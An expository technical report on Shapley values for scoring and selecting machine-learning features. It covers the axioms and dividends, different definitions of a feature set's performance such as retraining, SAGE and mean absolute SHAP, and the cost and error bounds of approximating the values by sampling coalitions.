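# Shapley values of features for importance and selection: approximations that restrict coalitions, and what they assume

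## What is the Shapley value of a feature?

In machine learning, a model is a function that makes a prediction about a case from several measurements, called features. For example, a model might predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year from their age, years of education, marital status and weekly working hours. The Shapley value of a feature is a number that represents its share of the model's performance. Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953 in cooperative game theory, the study of how members of a group might divide what they produce together. Data scientists now use it to report which features matter to a model (feature importance) and to decide which ones to keep (feature selection).

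Scoring features is hard because the usefulness of one depends on which others the model has. The temperature in Celsius helps a great deal in predicting ice cream sales, but not at all if the model already has the temperature in Fahrenheit. Deleting a feature and measuring how much performance drops tests it with all the other features present, while training a model on that feature alone tests it with none of them. The Shapley value averages the feature's contribution over every subset of the other features.

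### Coalitions and marginal contributions

A coalition is a subset of the features, treated as the only ones available to the model. A value function, or game, is a rule $v$ that gives each coalition a number. In a performance game, $v(S)$ is the goodness of fit, on a test set, of a model trained only on the features in coalition $S$. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) uses this game for feature selection. In a prediction game, $v(S)$ is the model's output for one particular input when it has only the features in $S$, so the scores explain that single prediction. *Feature Attribution* (Acharya and de Raaij, 2026), a set of Harvard lecture notes, uses a prediction game to break down an income model's output for one person. The algebra is the same for both kinds of game, and the examples below are performance games.

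The empty coalition has value zero by convention. A model with no features can still get some answers right by always guessing the most common one, so let $v(S)$ be the accuracy of a model with the features in $S$ minus the accuracy of that guess, in percentage points.

Now take four features. A and B each add 10 points of accuracy alone, and 12 together. C and D each add nothing alone, and 6 together. The two pairs do not interact, so their gains simply add up. There are 16 coalitions, and a small table holds all their values:

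| | neither C nor D | one of C and D | both C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither A nor B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| one of A and B | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| both A and B | 12 | 12 | 18 |

The marginal contribution of feature $i$ to a coalition $S$ is the change in value when $i$ joins, $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$. For A it is 10 without B and 2 with B. For C it is 0 without D and 6 with D.

### Two formulas for one average

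Put the features in a random order, with all orders equally likely, and add them to the model one at a time. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defines a player's value as the expected marginal contribution to whichever players happen to come earlier. Written out for $n$ features, with $P_i^{\pi}$ for the features that precede $i$ in the order $\pi$, this is

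$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\right].$$

We can find the Shapley values without listing all 24 orders of the four features. A adds 10 in the half of the orders where it comes before B and 2 in the other half, so its Shapley value is the average, 6, and so is B's. C adds 0 in the half where it comes before D and 6 in the other half, so C and D each have a Shapley value of 3.

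Many orders put the same features ahead of $i$, and grouping them gives the second formula. If the features in $S$ come first, they can stand in $|S|!$ different orders, and the features after $i$ in $(n-|S|-1)!$ orders. A coalition of $s$ features therefore has the weight $w_s=s!\,(n-s-1)!/n!$, and

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}w_{|S|}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right],$$

where $N$ is the set of all features. With four features, the weight is 1/4 for the empty coalition, 1/12 for each of the three coalitions of size one, 1/12 for each of the three of size two, and 1/4 for the single coalition of size three. Every size thus gets a total weight of 1/4. *ShapG* (2024) gives the general reading: draw a coalition size from 0 to $n-1$ with equal chances, then draw a coalition of that size with equal chances, and take the expected gain.

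Weighting every coalition equally gives another score, the Banzhaf value. Acharya and de Raaij explain that nearly all coalitions of a large feature set contain about half the features, so this plain average almost ignores very small and very large coalitions. The Banzhaf value equals the Shapley value in the four-feature example, but it differs when three or more features interact, and its scores then need not add up to the model's performance.

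### What the axioms mean for features

Shapley arrived at the average by writing down conditions that a fair division should meet and proving that exactly one rule meets them all.

Efficiency means that the scores add up to $v(N)$, the performance with all features present. In the example, 6 + 6 + 3 + 3 = 18. This holds because the gains along any single order add up to the final value, since each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. Symmetry means that two features with the same marginal contribution to every coalition get the same score, as A and B do. A null player is a feature that never changes the value of any coalition, and its score is zero. An example is a random number attached to each row, assuming that the model learns to ignore it.

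Additivity means that when two games over the same features are summed, each feature's score in the summed game is the sum of its scores in the two games. Rozemberczki and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier and two sets of data points, where a feature's scores on the two sets add up to its score on the pooled data. This requires a performance measure that adds up over data points, such as total log loss. Average accuracy also works if each set is weighted by its size.

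Of the four, additivity is the hardest to defend as a matter of fairness. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, calls it the axiom with the least normative content, a mathematical property that keeps the computation simple. A data scientist who rejects it can still arrive at the same scores, because the economist H. Peyton Young showed in 1985 that one can drop both additivity and the null-player axiom and replace them with marginality: a player's score depends only on that player's own marginal contributions. Together with efficiency and symmetry, this again singles out the Shapley value. For features that seems the better argument, since hardly anyone would want the score of age to change when no marginal contribution of age has changed. (The count of axioms varies between texts for a duller reason. Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, lists three,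 with an efficiency axiom worded so that it covers null players too.)

These conditions all concern how to divide the value of an already chosen game, not how accuracy changes after a data scientist removes features.

### Dividends

A marginal contribution mixes a feature's own effect with its interactions. Dividends separate them. The dividend of a set $T$, also called its Möbius coefficient or, after the economist John Harsanyi, its Harsanyi dividend, is

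$$m(T)=\sum_{S\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|S|}\,v(S).$$

*Top-$k$ Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) describes the dividend of $T$ as the part of $v$ that the members of $T$ create jointly and that no smaller subset of them creates. The recursive form, which subtracts the dividends of all the smaller sets inside $T$ from $v(T)$, is easier to compute by hand. The dividend is 10 for A alone and 10 for B alone. For A and B together it is 12 − 10 − 10 = −8. For C and D it is 0 each, and for the two together it is 6 − 0 − 0 = 6. A and C together have the value 10, which A's own dividend already accounts for, so their joint dividend is 0. Every other set that mixes the two pairs also has a dividend of 0. Only four of the 15 non-empty sets therefore have a non-zero dividend.

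Nothing is lost in the translation, since adding up the dividends of all the sets inside a coalition gives back its value:

$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}m(T).$$

The Shapley value has a very short form in these terms. Add the features in a random order again. The dividend $m(T)$ enters the total at the moment when the last member of $T$ arrives, and it counts towards that feature's marginal contribution. Each member of $T$ is equally likely to be the last, with probability $1/|T|$. Hence

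$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{m(T)}{|T|}.$$

The Shapley value splits each set's dividend equally among its members. A gets 10 − 8/2 = 6, and C gets 0 + 6/2 = 3, as before. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) reaches the same result by substituting the definition of the dividends into this sum and collecting terms until the subset formula appears.

Dividends also show why only one rule satisfies the axioms. Any game is a sum of games, one for each set $T$, in which a coalition has the value $m(T)$ if it contains all of $T$ and 0 otherwise. (Game theorists call these unanimity games when $m(T) = 1$.) In each of these games, the features outside $T$ are null players and get zero. The features in $T$ are symmetric, so they get equal scores, and by efficiency those scores sum to $m(T)$. Each score is therefore $m(T)/|T|$. By additivity, a feature's score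 in the original game is the sum of its scores in these games, which gives the formula above. The lecture notes *The Shapley value* also prove uniqueness with unanimity games.

Splitting each dividend equally is a choice based on the symmetry axiom. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) describes a family of rules, the Harsanyi set, that use other weights to divide each dividend among the features in that dividend's set. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (2025) includes one of these rules, the proportional Shapley value, which gives each feature a share proportional to what it achieves alone. In the four-feature example, this rule is undefined for C and D because both achieve 0 alone, which makes their weights 0/0.

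### Redundancy and synergy

The sign of a pair's dividend tells two situations apart. A and B have a negative one because they carry partly the same information, so the second to arrive has less left to add. This is redundancy. C and D have a positive one because each is useless without the other, which is synergy. A familiar case of synergy is a pair of features that predicts the answer only through whether the two agree. Simpler tests of importance go wrong on these two pairs in opposite directions:

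| Feature | Gain when used alone | Loss when removed from the full set | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Sum | 20 | 16 | 18 |

C and D look worthless when each feature is tested alone, but three times as important as A and B when features are removed one at a time. In this example, each feature's Shapley value is halfway between its results on the two tests because no set of more than two features interacts, but this does not always hold.

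A and B are only partly redundant. A strictly redundant feature adds nothing to performance once all the others are available. If B were an exact copy of A, each would have a value of 10 alone, and the pair would also have a value of 10. Their dividend would then be −10, and each would get a Shapley value of 5, even though removing either one would not reduce performance.

With more than two features, the sign of a dividend is harder to interpret. Shapley's 1967 paper has an example in which players hold single gloves. A left and a right glove together are worth a dollar, and unpaired gloves are worth nothing. With one left glove and two right ones, each right glove forms a synergy of 1 with the left, but only one pair can be made, so the dividend of all three gloves is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Each right glove gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 of a dollar, which matches the 0.167 in Shapley's table, and the left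 glove gets 2/3. The three-way dividend is negative because the two right gloves are redundant, yet the dividend of those two without the left glove is zero. With three exact copies of a 10-point feature, each pair has a dividend of −10 and all three together have a dividend of +10, although the copies are not synergistic in the ordinary sense.

A dividend in a performance game is also a net effect over the whole dataset. If two features duplicate each other on some rows and complement each other on others, those effects can cancel.

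### Why exact values are expensive

The subset formula for one feature sums over all $2^{n-1}$ coalitions without it and needs the value of each one with and without the feature added, so it uses the values of all $2^n$ coalitions. The ordering formula has $n!$ terms, but different orders pass through the same coalitions, so it also needs only $2^n$ evaluations. The same evaluations are enough to compute the Shapley value of every feature.

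Computing exact Shapley values for four features requires the values of 16 coalitions. Twenty features require 1,048,576, and thirty require more than a billion. In the feature-selection game, finding each coalition's value requires training a model. At one second per model, twenty features take 12 days and thirty take 34 years.

Every weight in the formula is positive, so a change in the value of any coalition changes at least one player's score. It is therefore unsafe to leave out coalitions without knowing something about the game. Some games have a special structure that allows faster exact computation. *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified $O(n^2)$ Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) treats product games, where the work grows only with the square of the number of players. For general games, according to the same paper, exact computation takes exponentially many coalition values.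 The usual alternative is to evaluate some of the coalitions and accept an error. Choosing the coalitions at random gives ordinary sampling error, while the accuracy of a method that skips coalitions by rule depends on how well the assumption behind the rule holds.

### Three assumptions that would make it cheaper

We can state each of those assumptions precisely as a claim about which dividends are zero or close enough to zero to ignore.

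One is that interactions are of low order, where the order of an interaction is the number of features in the set. *Polyhedral Methods for Cooperative Games* (2026) calls a game $k$-additive if every set of more than $k$ features has a dividend of zero. Such a game has only

$$\binom{n}{1}+\binom{n}{2}+\dots+\binom{n}{k}$$

unknown numbers. For twenty features and $k=2$ that is 210, where the unrestricted game has over a million. At $k=1$ there are no interactions at all, a feature adds the same amount to every coalition, and one measurement per feature settles everything. Methods that evaluate only small coalitions depend on some version of this assumption.

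Another assumption is that interactions are sparse, meaning few in number, whatever their order. A game of twenty features whose only interaction involves ten of them is sparse but not of low order, while a game in which all 190 pairs interact, and no larger group does, is of low order but not sparse. Using sparsity also requires a search for the non-zero dividends.

The remaining assumption is that features interact only with known neighbours. Here the analyst has some outside knowledge, for instance a graph that links related features, and takes the dividend of any set that crosses between unrelated groups to be zero. If A interacts only with B, then A's Shapley value is

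$$\phi_A=\tfrac12\left[v(\{A\})-v(\varnothing)\right]+\tfrac12\left[v(\{A,B\})-v(\{B\})\right]=\tfrac12\cdot 10+\tfrac12\cdot 2=6,$$

which takes four coalition values instead of sixteen. The saving is real only if the graph is right.

The four-feature example satisfies all three assumptions. Copied features are harder to handle, and ordinary data tables often contain near-copies. Suppose a table has five exact copies of a 10-point feature. Every set of copies then has a non-zero dividend, +10 if its size is odd and −10 if it is even, which gives 31 non-zero dividends of orders one to five. Each copy's true Shapley value is 2, but if only the dividends of single features and pairs are kept, the formula gives 10 − 4 × 5 = −10. (A method that fits pair terms to measured coalition values would choose other coefficients and should do better.) The low-order assumption fails badly here, and the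 sparsity assumption does not hold much better. However, an analyst who knows which five columns are copies, and that they interact with nothing else, can get the exact answer from 32 coalitions, however many other features the table has.

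## What counts as the performance of a set of features?

The formulas above take the value function $v$ as given. For features, the analyst has to choose it, and the same feature in the same dataset can have a positive, zero or negative Shapley value depending on the choice. Definitions of $v$ differ in how they remove the features outside the coalition, either by training a model without them or by averaging them out of a trained model. They also differ in whether they compare the predictions with the true target.

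### Retraining on every subset

The feature selection game of Rozemberczki and colleagues retrains the model for each coalition. With the score of the best constant guess subtracted, as before, its value function is

$$v(S)=g\big(y,\hat f_S(x_S)\big)-g\big(y,\hat f_\varnothing\big),$$

where $\hat f_S$ is the model trained on the columns in $S$, $\hat f_\varnothing$ is the constant guess, and $g$ measures the fit on test data. The scores belong to the data and the learning algorithm together, so a column with a U-shaped effect can be worth a lot to boosted trees and nothing to a linear regression.

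Statisticians used this game long before machine learning did, with linear regression as the model and R², the share of the target's variance that the regression explains, as the measure of fit. In 1980, Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed averaging each regressor's gain in R² over all orders in which the regressors can enter the model. Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, lists the repeated reinventions of this method under new names in other fields, and credits Stufken with pointing out in 1992 that one of these versions was the Shapley value. Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001), in *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*, arrived at the method again from game theory, and used it to address correlated regressors that seem useful but get negative contributions to R².

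For two regressors with variance 1, coefficients $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ and correlation $\rho$, Grömping's formula for the explained variance that goes to the first one is

$$\beta_1^2+\beta_1\beta_2\rho+\tfrac12\left(\beta_2^2-\beta_1^2\right)\rho^2.$$

If $\beta_1=0$, the first regressor is useless once the second is included, but its share is still $\tfrac12\beta_2^2\rho^2$, which is 18% of the explained variance at a correlation of 0.6. Grömping does not consider this a fault when the question is causal. The regression equation is the same whether the first regressor drives the second, which in turn drives the target, or is only a by-product of the second, and it deserves credit only in the former case. Feldman's alternative uses the data to weight the orders so that a regressor with a zero coefficient always gets a zero share.

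### Why retrained scores can be negative

Adding a regressor never lowers R² on the training rows, because least squares can always set the new coefficient to zero, so the shares above are never negative. Shares computed on test data can be. A model trained on a finite table fits chance patterns in a useless column, which makes its predictions on new rows slightly worse. In ordinary linear regression with 100 training rows, each useless column raises the expected squared error on new rows by roughly 1% of the noise variance. If that happens in most coalitions, the column's average contribution is below zero. The test set is also finite, which adds noise that can raise or lower a column's share.

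### The best achievable performance

Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, take the training procedure out of the definition. Their value function is

$$v(S)=\max_{f\in\mathcal F_S}V(f,P)-\max_{f\in\mathcal F_\varnothing}V(f,P),$$

where $P$ is the population that the rows come from, $V$ is a measure of predictiveness such as R² or accuracy, and $\mathcal F_S$ contains all functions that ignore the features outside $S$. A function that ignores feature $i$ is still available after $i$ joins, so the value cannot fall and no true score is negative.

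Nobody can observe these maxima, and estimating them again requires retraining. With $n$ rows, the procedure draws $m=\gamma n$ coalitions at random and trains a model on each distinct one. It measures the fit by cross-fitting, which splits the rows into, say, five parts and tests on each part a model trained on the other four. A weighted regression then turns the coalition values into scores, for reasons a later section explains. Individual estimates can still be negative, but in practice Williamson and Feng find that the negative ones are close to zero and have confidence intervals that include zero.

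The intervals come from splitting the error in two. One part arises because the table has only $n$ rows, the other because the procedure samples only $m$ coalitions. For large $n$ the estimates are approximately normal around the true scores, with covariance

$$\frac1n\left(\Sigma_{\text{rows}}+\frac1\gamma\,\Sigma_{\text{coalitions}}\right).$$

Plugging in estimates of both matrices gives a standard error for each feature, and the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is a 95% interval. Once the number of coalitions is a few times the number of rows, drawing more helps little, because it does not reduce the first term. The theorem assumes that the fitted model for every coalition approaches the best one faster than $n^{-1/4}$, which boosted trees do not necessarily do. It also fails for a feature whose true score is exactly zero, where the first term vanishes, so the test for zero importance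 uses two separate parts of the data.

Williamson and Feng simulated data with 200 features, of which three determined the target, four more were correlated with those three, and 193 were noise. They generated 1,000 datasets at each of several sizes from 500 to 4,000 rows and fitted boosted trees. The coverage of the 95% intervals rose to 95% as the number of rows increased, even though boosted trees may violate the theorem's condition. One feature had no part in producing the target but had a correlation of 0.7 with a feature that did. Its true score was 0.04, compared with 0.19 for the feature it was correlated with.

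They also scored 37 features for predicting death in hospital from 4,000 intensive care records, once with boosted trees and once with neural networks. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.71, where 1 means identical order. For rankings by mean absolute SHAP, described below, tau was only 0.37. This is good evidence that the population score depends less on the choice of model than mean absolute SHAP does, though the intervals were wide.

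Each analysis took two hours and needed models for only 119 distinct coalitions. Under the paper's sampling weights, however, about 60% of the draws should land on coalitions of 3 to 34 features, where repeats are rare, so 4,000 draws would give well over a thousand distinct coalitions. One would expect a count near 119 if the weight of a single coalition had been applied to its whole size class. The procedure as written may therefore take longer than two hours.

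### One trained model, with features averaged out

Retraining says little about a particular model that is already in use. For that purpose Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, introduced SAGE, short for Shapley additive global importance. It keeps one model $f$, trained on all features, and replaces its output by an average over the features it does not get:

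$$f_S(x_S)=\mathbb E\left[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\right].$$

The value of a coalition is the resulting drop in expected loss $\ell$ compared with always predicting the mean output:

$$v_f(S)=\mathbb E\left[\ell(f_\varnothing,Y)\right]-\mathbb E\left[\ell(f_S(X_S),Y)\right].$$

If $f$ is the best possible predictor and the loss is squared error or cross-entropy (the usual loss for predicted probabilities), then $f_S$ is also the best predictor from $S$, and SAGE gives the same scores as the population definition. Real models predict less well than the best possible predictor. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) proves that the main error in estimating the ideal SAGE score is a weighted sum, over all coalitions, of how much worse the restricted models are than the best ones. Adding test rows does not remove this error.

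### Marginal or conditional filling-in

The average in $f_S$ needs a distribution for the missing features. The definition above is conditional: it draws them from rows that match the known values. The marginal alternative ignores the known values,

$$\tilde f_S(x_S)=\mathbb E\left[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\right],$$

where $\bar S$ is the set of missing features and the expectation runs over the whole table. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two agree only when the features are independent.

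Suppose a table lists temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and a model predicts ice cream sales from the Celsius column alone. Because Fahrenheit reveals Celsius, conditional filling-in gives the two columns equal scores even though the model ignores Fahrenheit. Marginal filling-in gives Celsius the whole score and Fahrenheit zero.

The same effect is milder when the correlation is weaker. Suppose two normally distributed features have variance 1 and correlation 0.6, and both the target and the model's output equal the first feature. With squared error and conditional filling-in, the first feature alone is worth 1, the second alone 0.36, and the pair 1. The Shapley values are 0.82 and 0.18, the same split as in the regression formula. Marginal filling-in gives 1 and 0. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance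 Measures*, ran this case 100 times with gradient boosting on 10,000 rows, and the unused feature got a non-zero score. They regard that as a false discovery because they think a feature should score zero exactly when it adds no information beyond what all the others provide.

Researchers have disagreed since the early SHAP papers about whether the marginal or conditional version is right. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the marginal version on causal grounds, distinguishing between observing a value and setting it. Covert and colleagues prefer the conditional version, partly because marginal filling-in gives the model impossible inputs, such as 30 degrees Celsius together with 40 degrees Fahrenheit. They also warn that a sensitive attribute such as race can get a marginal score of zero while the model relies on postal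 codes correlated with it. Marginal scores describe which columns the model's formula uses, while conditional scores describe which columns carry the information. Someone deciding which measurements to collect needs conditional scores or retraining.

The marginal version is much easier to compute. Covert and colleagues define SAGE with the conditional version but use the marginal one in their experiments. The R package described in *xplainfi* (2026) offers both under separate names.

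Conditional averages require either a model of how the features depend on each other or a regression that predicts $f(x)$ from the features in $S$. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, used TabPFN for the regression. TabPFN is a network pre-trained on over 100 million synthetic tables that takes a new table as context and predicts without further training. They evaluated every coalition of eight normally distributed features. Methods that assumed roughly normal data were the most accurate in this test, but they became notably less accurate when the data followed a different distribution. TabPFN beat the generative methods at correlations of 0.5 and 0.9 between neighbouring features.

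### How SAGE works and how well it did

The algorithm estimates all the scores together:

1. Draw a row with its true target, and a random order of the features.
2. Start from the loss of the mean prediction on that row.
3. Reveal the features one at a time. After each, fill in the missing ones several times, average the model's outputs, and compute the new loss.
4. Credit the drop in loss to the feature just revealed.
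5. Repeat with new rows and orders, and average the credits.

The variance of the estimates is inversely proportional to the number of repetitions. The procedure can stop when the largest standard error is below, say, 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. If absent features are filled in from their marginal distribution, the estimates converge to the Shapley values of the marginal game, and more repetitions do not change that.

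Covert and colleagues tested SAGE on five datasets with between 12 and 784 features. They drew 5,000 random feature subsets per dataset (1,500 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images), retrained a model on each subset, and correlated the model's performance with the sum of the included features' scores. They compared SAGE with a permutation test, which shuffles one column and measures how much worse the model performs; ablation, which deletes one column and retrains the model; and models trained on one feature alone.

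| Dataset (features) | SAGE | Permutation test | Ablation | One feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing (16) | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.978 | 0.967 |
| Bike demand (12) | 0.982 | 0.980 | 0.965 | 0.959 |
| Credit quality (20) | 0.957 | 0.957 | 0.262 | 0.954 |
| Breast cancer genes (50) | 0.861 | 0.858 | −0.037 | 0.872 |
| MNIST pixels (784) | 0.487 | 0.486 | −0.454 | 0.487 |

Ablation performs very poorly when many features overlap, because any change in performance after removing one pixel is just training noise. But SAGE never beats the permutation test by more than 0.003, so this experiment gives little reason to spend extra computation on averaging over coalitions. The correlations on MNIST are low because no sum of individual scores can track performance closely when a few hundred pixels already contain most of what the rest could add.

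A second use, finding corrupted data, looks more convincing. In the bank data, the researchers corrupted one column of the test set at a time, for example by shifting the month by one or recording call durations in seconds instead of minutes. The model's accuracy fell, and a change in that column's SAGE score indicated the cause.

### A score without the target

The most common global score in practice is neither of these. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, gives each feature $i$ a Shapley value $\phi_i(x)$ in the prediction game for a single input $x$. Analysts then average the absolute values over the data:

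$$\bar\phi_i=\mathbb E\,|\phi_i(X)|.$$

This formula does not include the target $Y$. Suppose $a$ and $r$ are independent coin flips, each +1 or −1, and the target is $y=2a$. A model that was fitted to a chance pattern in the training data predicts $2a+r$. If the model is used only to predict the sign of $y$, it is always right, with or without $r$, so $r$ adds no accuracy to any coalition. But $r$ moves every prediction by 1, and its mean absolute SHAP value is half that of $a$.

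With squared error, the loss is 4 with no features, 0 with $a$ alone, 5 with $r$ alone and 1 with both. The definitions then give these scores:

| Definition | Score of $a$ | Score of $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 2 | 1 |
| Share of the output's variance | 4 | 1 |
| SAGE, squared error | 4 | −1 |
| Best achievable, squared error | 4 | 0 |

According to SAGE, this model would do better without $r$, and according to the population score, $r$ is worthless to any good model. The second row is easy to misread because *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) uses the name conditional SAGE for a score that measures squared error against the model's own full output instead of the target. That score also gives $r$ credit.

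The gap narrows for good models. If $f$ is the best possible predictor under squared error, adding a feature to a coalition reduces the mean squared error by the mean squared change in the prediction, so any feature that changes the predictions also reduces the error.

A model can also depend on a feature whose mean absolute SHAP value is zero. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, constructed an example with data on a ring. Marginal filling-in evaluates the model at points off the ring, and they chose its values there so that all SHAP values of one feature cancel to zero on the real data. Shuffling every column independently before computing the scores rules out such cases.

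### The definition also decides which interactions exist

The shortcuts in the rest of this report rely on most dividends being zero, and that depends on $v$ as much as on the data. Take a model that is a sum of one-feature terms, $f(x)=c+\sum_i g_i(x_i)$, where each $g_i$ averages to zero. With marginal filling-in and squared error, expanding the square gives

$$v(S)=\sum_{i\in S}\left[2\operatorname{Cov}(Y,g_i)-\operatorname{Var}(g_i)\right]-2\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq S}\operatorname{Cov}(g_i,g_j).$$

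This game has no interactions beyond pairs. If the table has five copies of a column and the model uses them equally, only single copies and pairs have nonzero dividends, whereas under retraining all 31 sets do. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2026) traces most difficulties in approximating SHAP to the distribution of the missing features and the number of terms an analyst estimates. The example of the copies shows that the choice of distribution affects how many terms there are to estimate.

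### What one coalition value costs

| Definition | Work for one coalition |
|---|---|
| R² of a linear regression | One least-squares fit |
| Retraining | One trained model, scored on the test rows |
| Best achievable performance | Five trained models with five-fold cross-fitting, plus any tuning |
| SAGE, marginal | No training; one model output per test row and filling-in |
| SAGE, conditional | As above, plus a sampler for the missing features, or one regression per coalition |

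Even without training, computing a coalition's value can take many model outputs. Covert and colleagues filled in missing features from 512 background rows for the bank data, whose test set has 4,521 rows. One coalition value over the full test set would take 2.3 million model outputs. Their algorithm avoids this by using a single row per coalition and averaging over repetitions. Computing the same scores by explaining the loss on every row separately and then averaging took 100 to 10,000 times as many model outputs.

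Mean absolute SHAP has no such shortcut, because the Shapley value must be computed for each row before taking the absolute value. In the intensive care study, a SHAP algorithm specialised for trees finished in minutes, but the general-purpose KernelSHAP took about 20 hours, ten times as long as the procedure that retrained models.

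## How accurate is random sampling of coalitions?

Random sampling requires no assumptions about which features interact. It replaces the average over all orders with an average over a random selection of them. The error depends on how many orders the analyst samples and on how much a feature's gain varies from one order to the next.

### Permutation sampling

The standard sampling algorithm comes from *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* (Castro, Gómez and Tejada, 2009), and later papers call it ApproShapley. It draws $m$ random orders of the features, adds the features one at a time in each order, credits each feature with the change in $v$ when it joins, and averages each feature's credits over the orders. SAGE runs the same loop, but each step computes the loss on a single row instead of the full coalition value.

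*Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan and colleagues, 2004) uses a slightly earlier version of this sampling method, disabling several elements of a neural network at once to measure what each contributes. The Contribution-Selection Algorithm, covered in the next section, builds on that estimator to select features. *Interpretable feature subset selection* (Tripathi, Hemachandra and Trivedi, 2020) adapts the 2009 algorithm for feature selection, and trains a classifier for a coalition only when that coalition appears in a sampled order.

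Each order requires $n$ coalition values, or $n-1$ after the first order, since $v(N)$ is always the same. Each intermediate value is used twice, first to calculate the gain from the feature just added and then to calculate the gain from the next one.

The estimate is unbiased because the Shapley value is defined as the expected gain of $i$ in a uniformly random order, and the mean gain over $m$ such orders has the same expectation. The gains of different features within one order depend on each other, but this does not change the expectation of any of them. The gains in every order add up to $v(N)$, so the estimates satisfy efficiency exactly for any $m$. Because the orders are independent, the variance of the estimate is $\sigma_i^2/m$, where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the feature's gain over all orders. This variance shrinks to zero as $m$ grows, so the estimator is consistent.

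In the four-feature example, A adds either 10 or 2 points with equal probability, so its contribution has a standard deviation of 4. The standard error is 0.4 after 100 random orders and 0.1 after 1,600. Evaluating all 16 coalitions would take far less work here, but 1,600 orders would still give a standard error of 0.1 if the table had a hundred more features that did not interact with A.

### The worst case

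Castro and colleagues used the central limit theorem to choose how many orders to sample. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, objected that the theorem is exact only in the limit, and that its error is unknown for a finite sample from an unknown distribution. They instead used Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for every sample size $m$ and requires knowing only the range of the gains.

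Suppose that the gains of feature $i$ lie in an interval of width $r$, and let $X$ be one gain minus its mean $\phi_i$. Hoeffding's lemma states that $\mathbb E[e^{sX}]\le e^{s^2r^2/8}$ for any $s$. With $m$ independent orders and $s>0$, Markov's inequality then gives

$$P(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i\ge\varepsilon)\le e^{-sm\varepsilon}\,\mathbb E[e^{sX}]^m\le \exp\!\left(\frac{ms^2r^2}{8}-sm\varepsilon\right).$$

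The right-hand side is smallest at $s=4\varepsilon/r^2$, where it equals $\exp(-2m\varepsilon^2/r^2)$. Underestimates have the same bound, which doubles the total:

$$P(|\hat\phi_i-\phi_i|\ge\varepsilon)\le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2m\varepsilon^2}{r^2}\right).$$

This is at most $\delta$ as soon as

$$m\ge\frac{r^2\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

If accuracy is measured as a fraction, a gain can be anything between −1 and 1, so $r=2$. For one feature, an error of at most 0.01, or one percentage point, with 95% confidence requires $4\times3.689/0.0002$, or about 73,800 orders. Covering twenty features at once means replacing $\delta$ with $\delta/20$, which raises the number to about 133,700. The number of features has no other effect on the bound.

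The number of features has a large effect on the amount of computation. With twenty features, sampling 73,800 orders requires 1.4 million coalition values, more than the exact calculation needs. Sampling starts to need fewer at 21 features. With thirty features and one second per model, it takes 25 days instead of 34 years, but it still requires training about two million models, which few people would do to score thirty features.

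### Why far fewer orders usually suffice

The bound has to cover a feature that adds 1 in half of the orders and subtracts 1 in the other half, which no real feature does. Suppose that twenty features together raise accuracy by 0.30 over the constant guess, and that accuracy never falls when a feature joins. Every gain $G$ then lies between 0 and 0.30. The variance is also limited, because $G^2\le v(N)\,G$ and therefore

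$$\sigma_i^2=\mathbb E[G^2]-\phi_i^2\le\phi_i\,\big(v(N)-\phi_i\big).$$

The average score is 0.30/20 = 0.015, and for a feature with that score the standard deviation is at most 0.065. Maleki and colleagues also give a bound for a known variance, $m\ge\sigma_i^2/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$, from Chebyshev's inequality. The same target of 0.01 with 95% confidence now looks very different:

| Knowledge about the gains | Method | Orders needed |
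|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and 1 | Hoeffding | 73,800 |
| Between 0 and 0.30 | Hoeffding | 1,660 |
| Also an average of 0.015 | Chebyshev | 855 |
| Also an average of 0.015 | Normal approximation | 165 |

These figures are approximate for retrained models, because a useless column can slightly lower accuracy on test data. An error of 0.01 is large, at two thirds of the average score, and reducing it to 0.001 multiplies every number in the table by 100.

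The normal approximation is least safe when gains are rare. Suppose a feature helps only when ten specific other features are all present. It comes last among those eleven in 1/11 of all orders, so there is a 15% chance that it shows no gain in 20 random orders. Both the estimate and its estimated standard error are then zero. Sampling requires no assumption about how many features interact, but it needs more draws when a feature's value comes from a large group.

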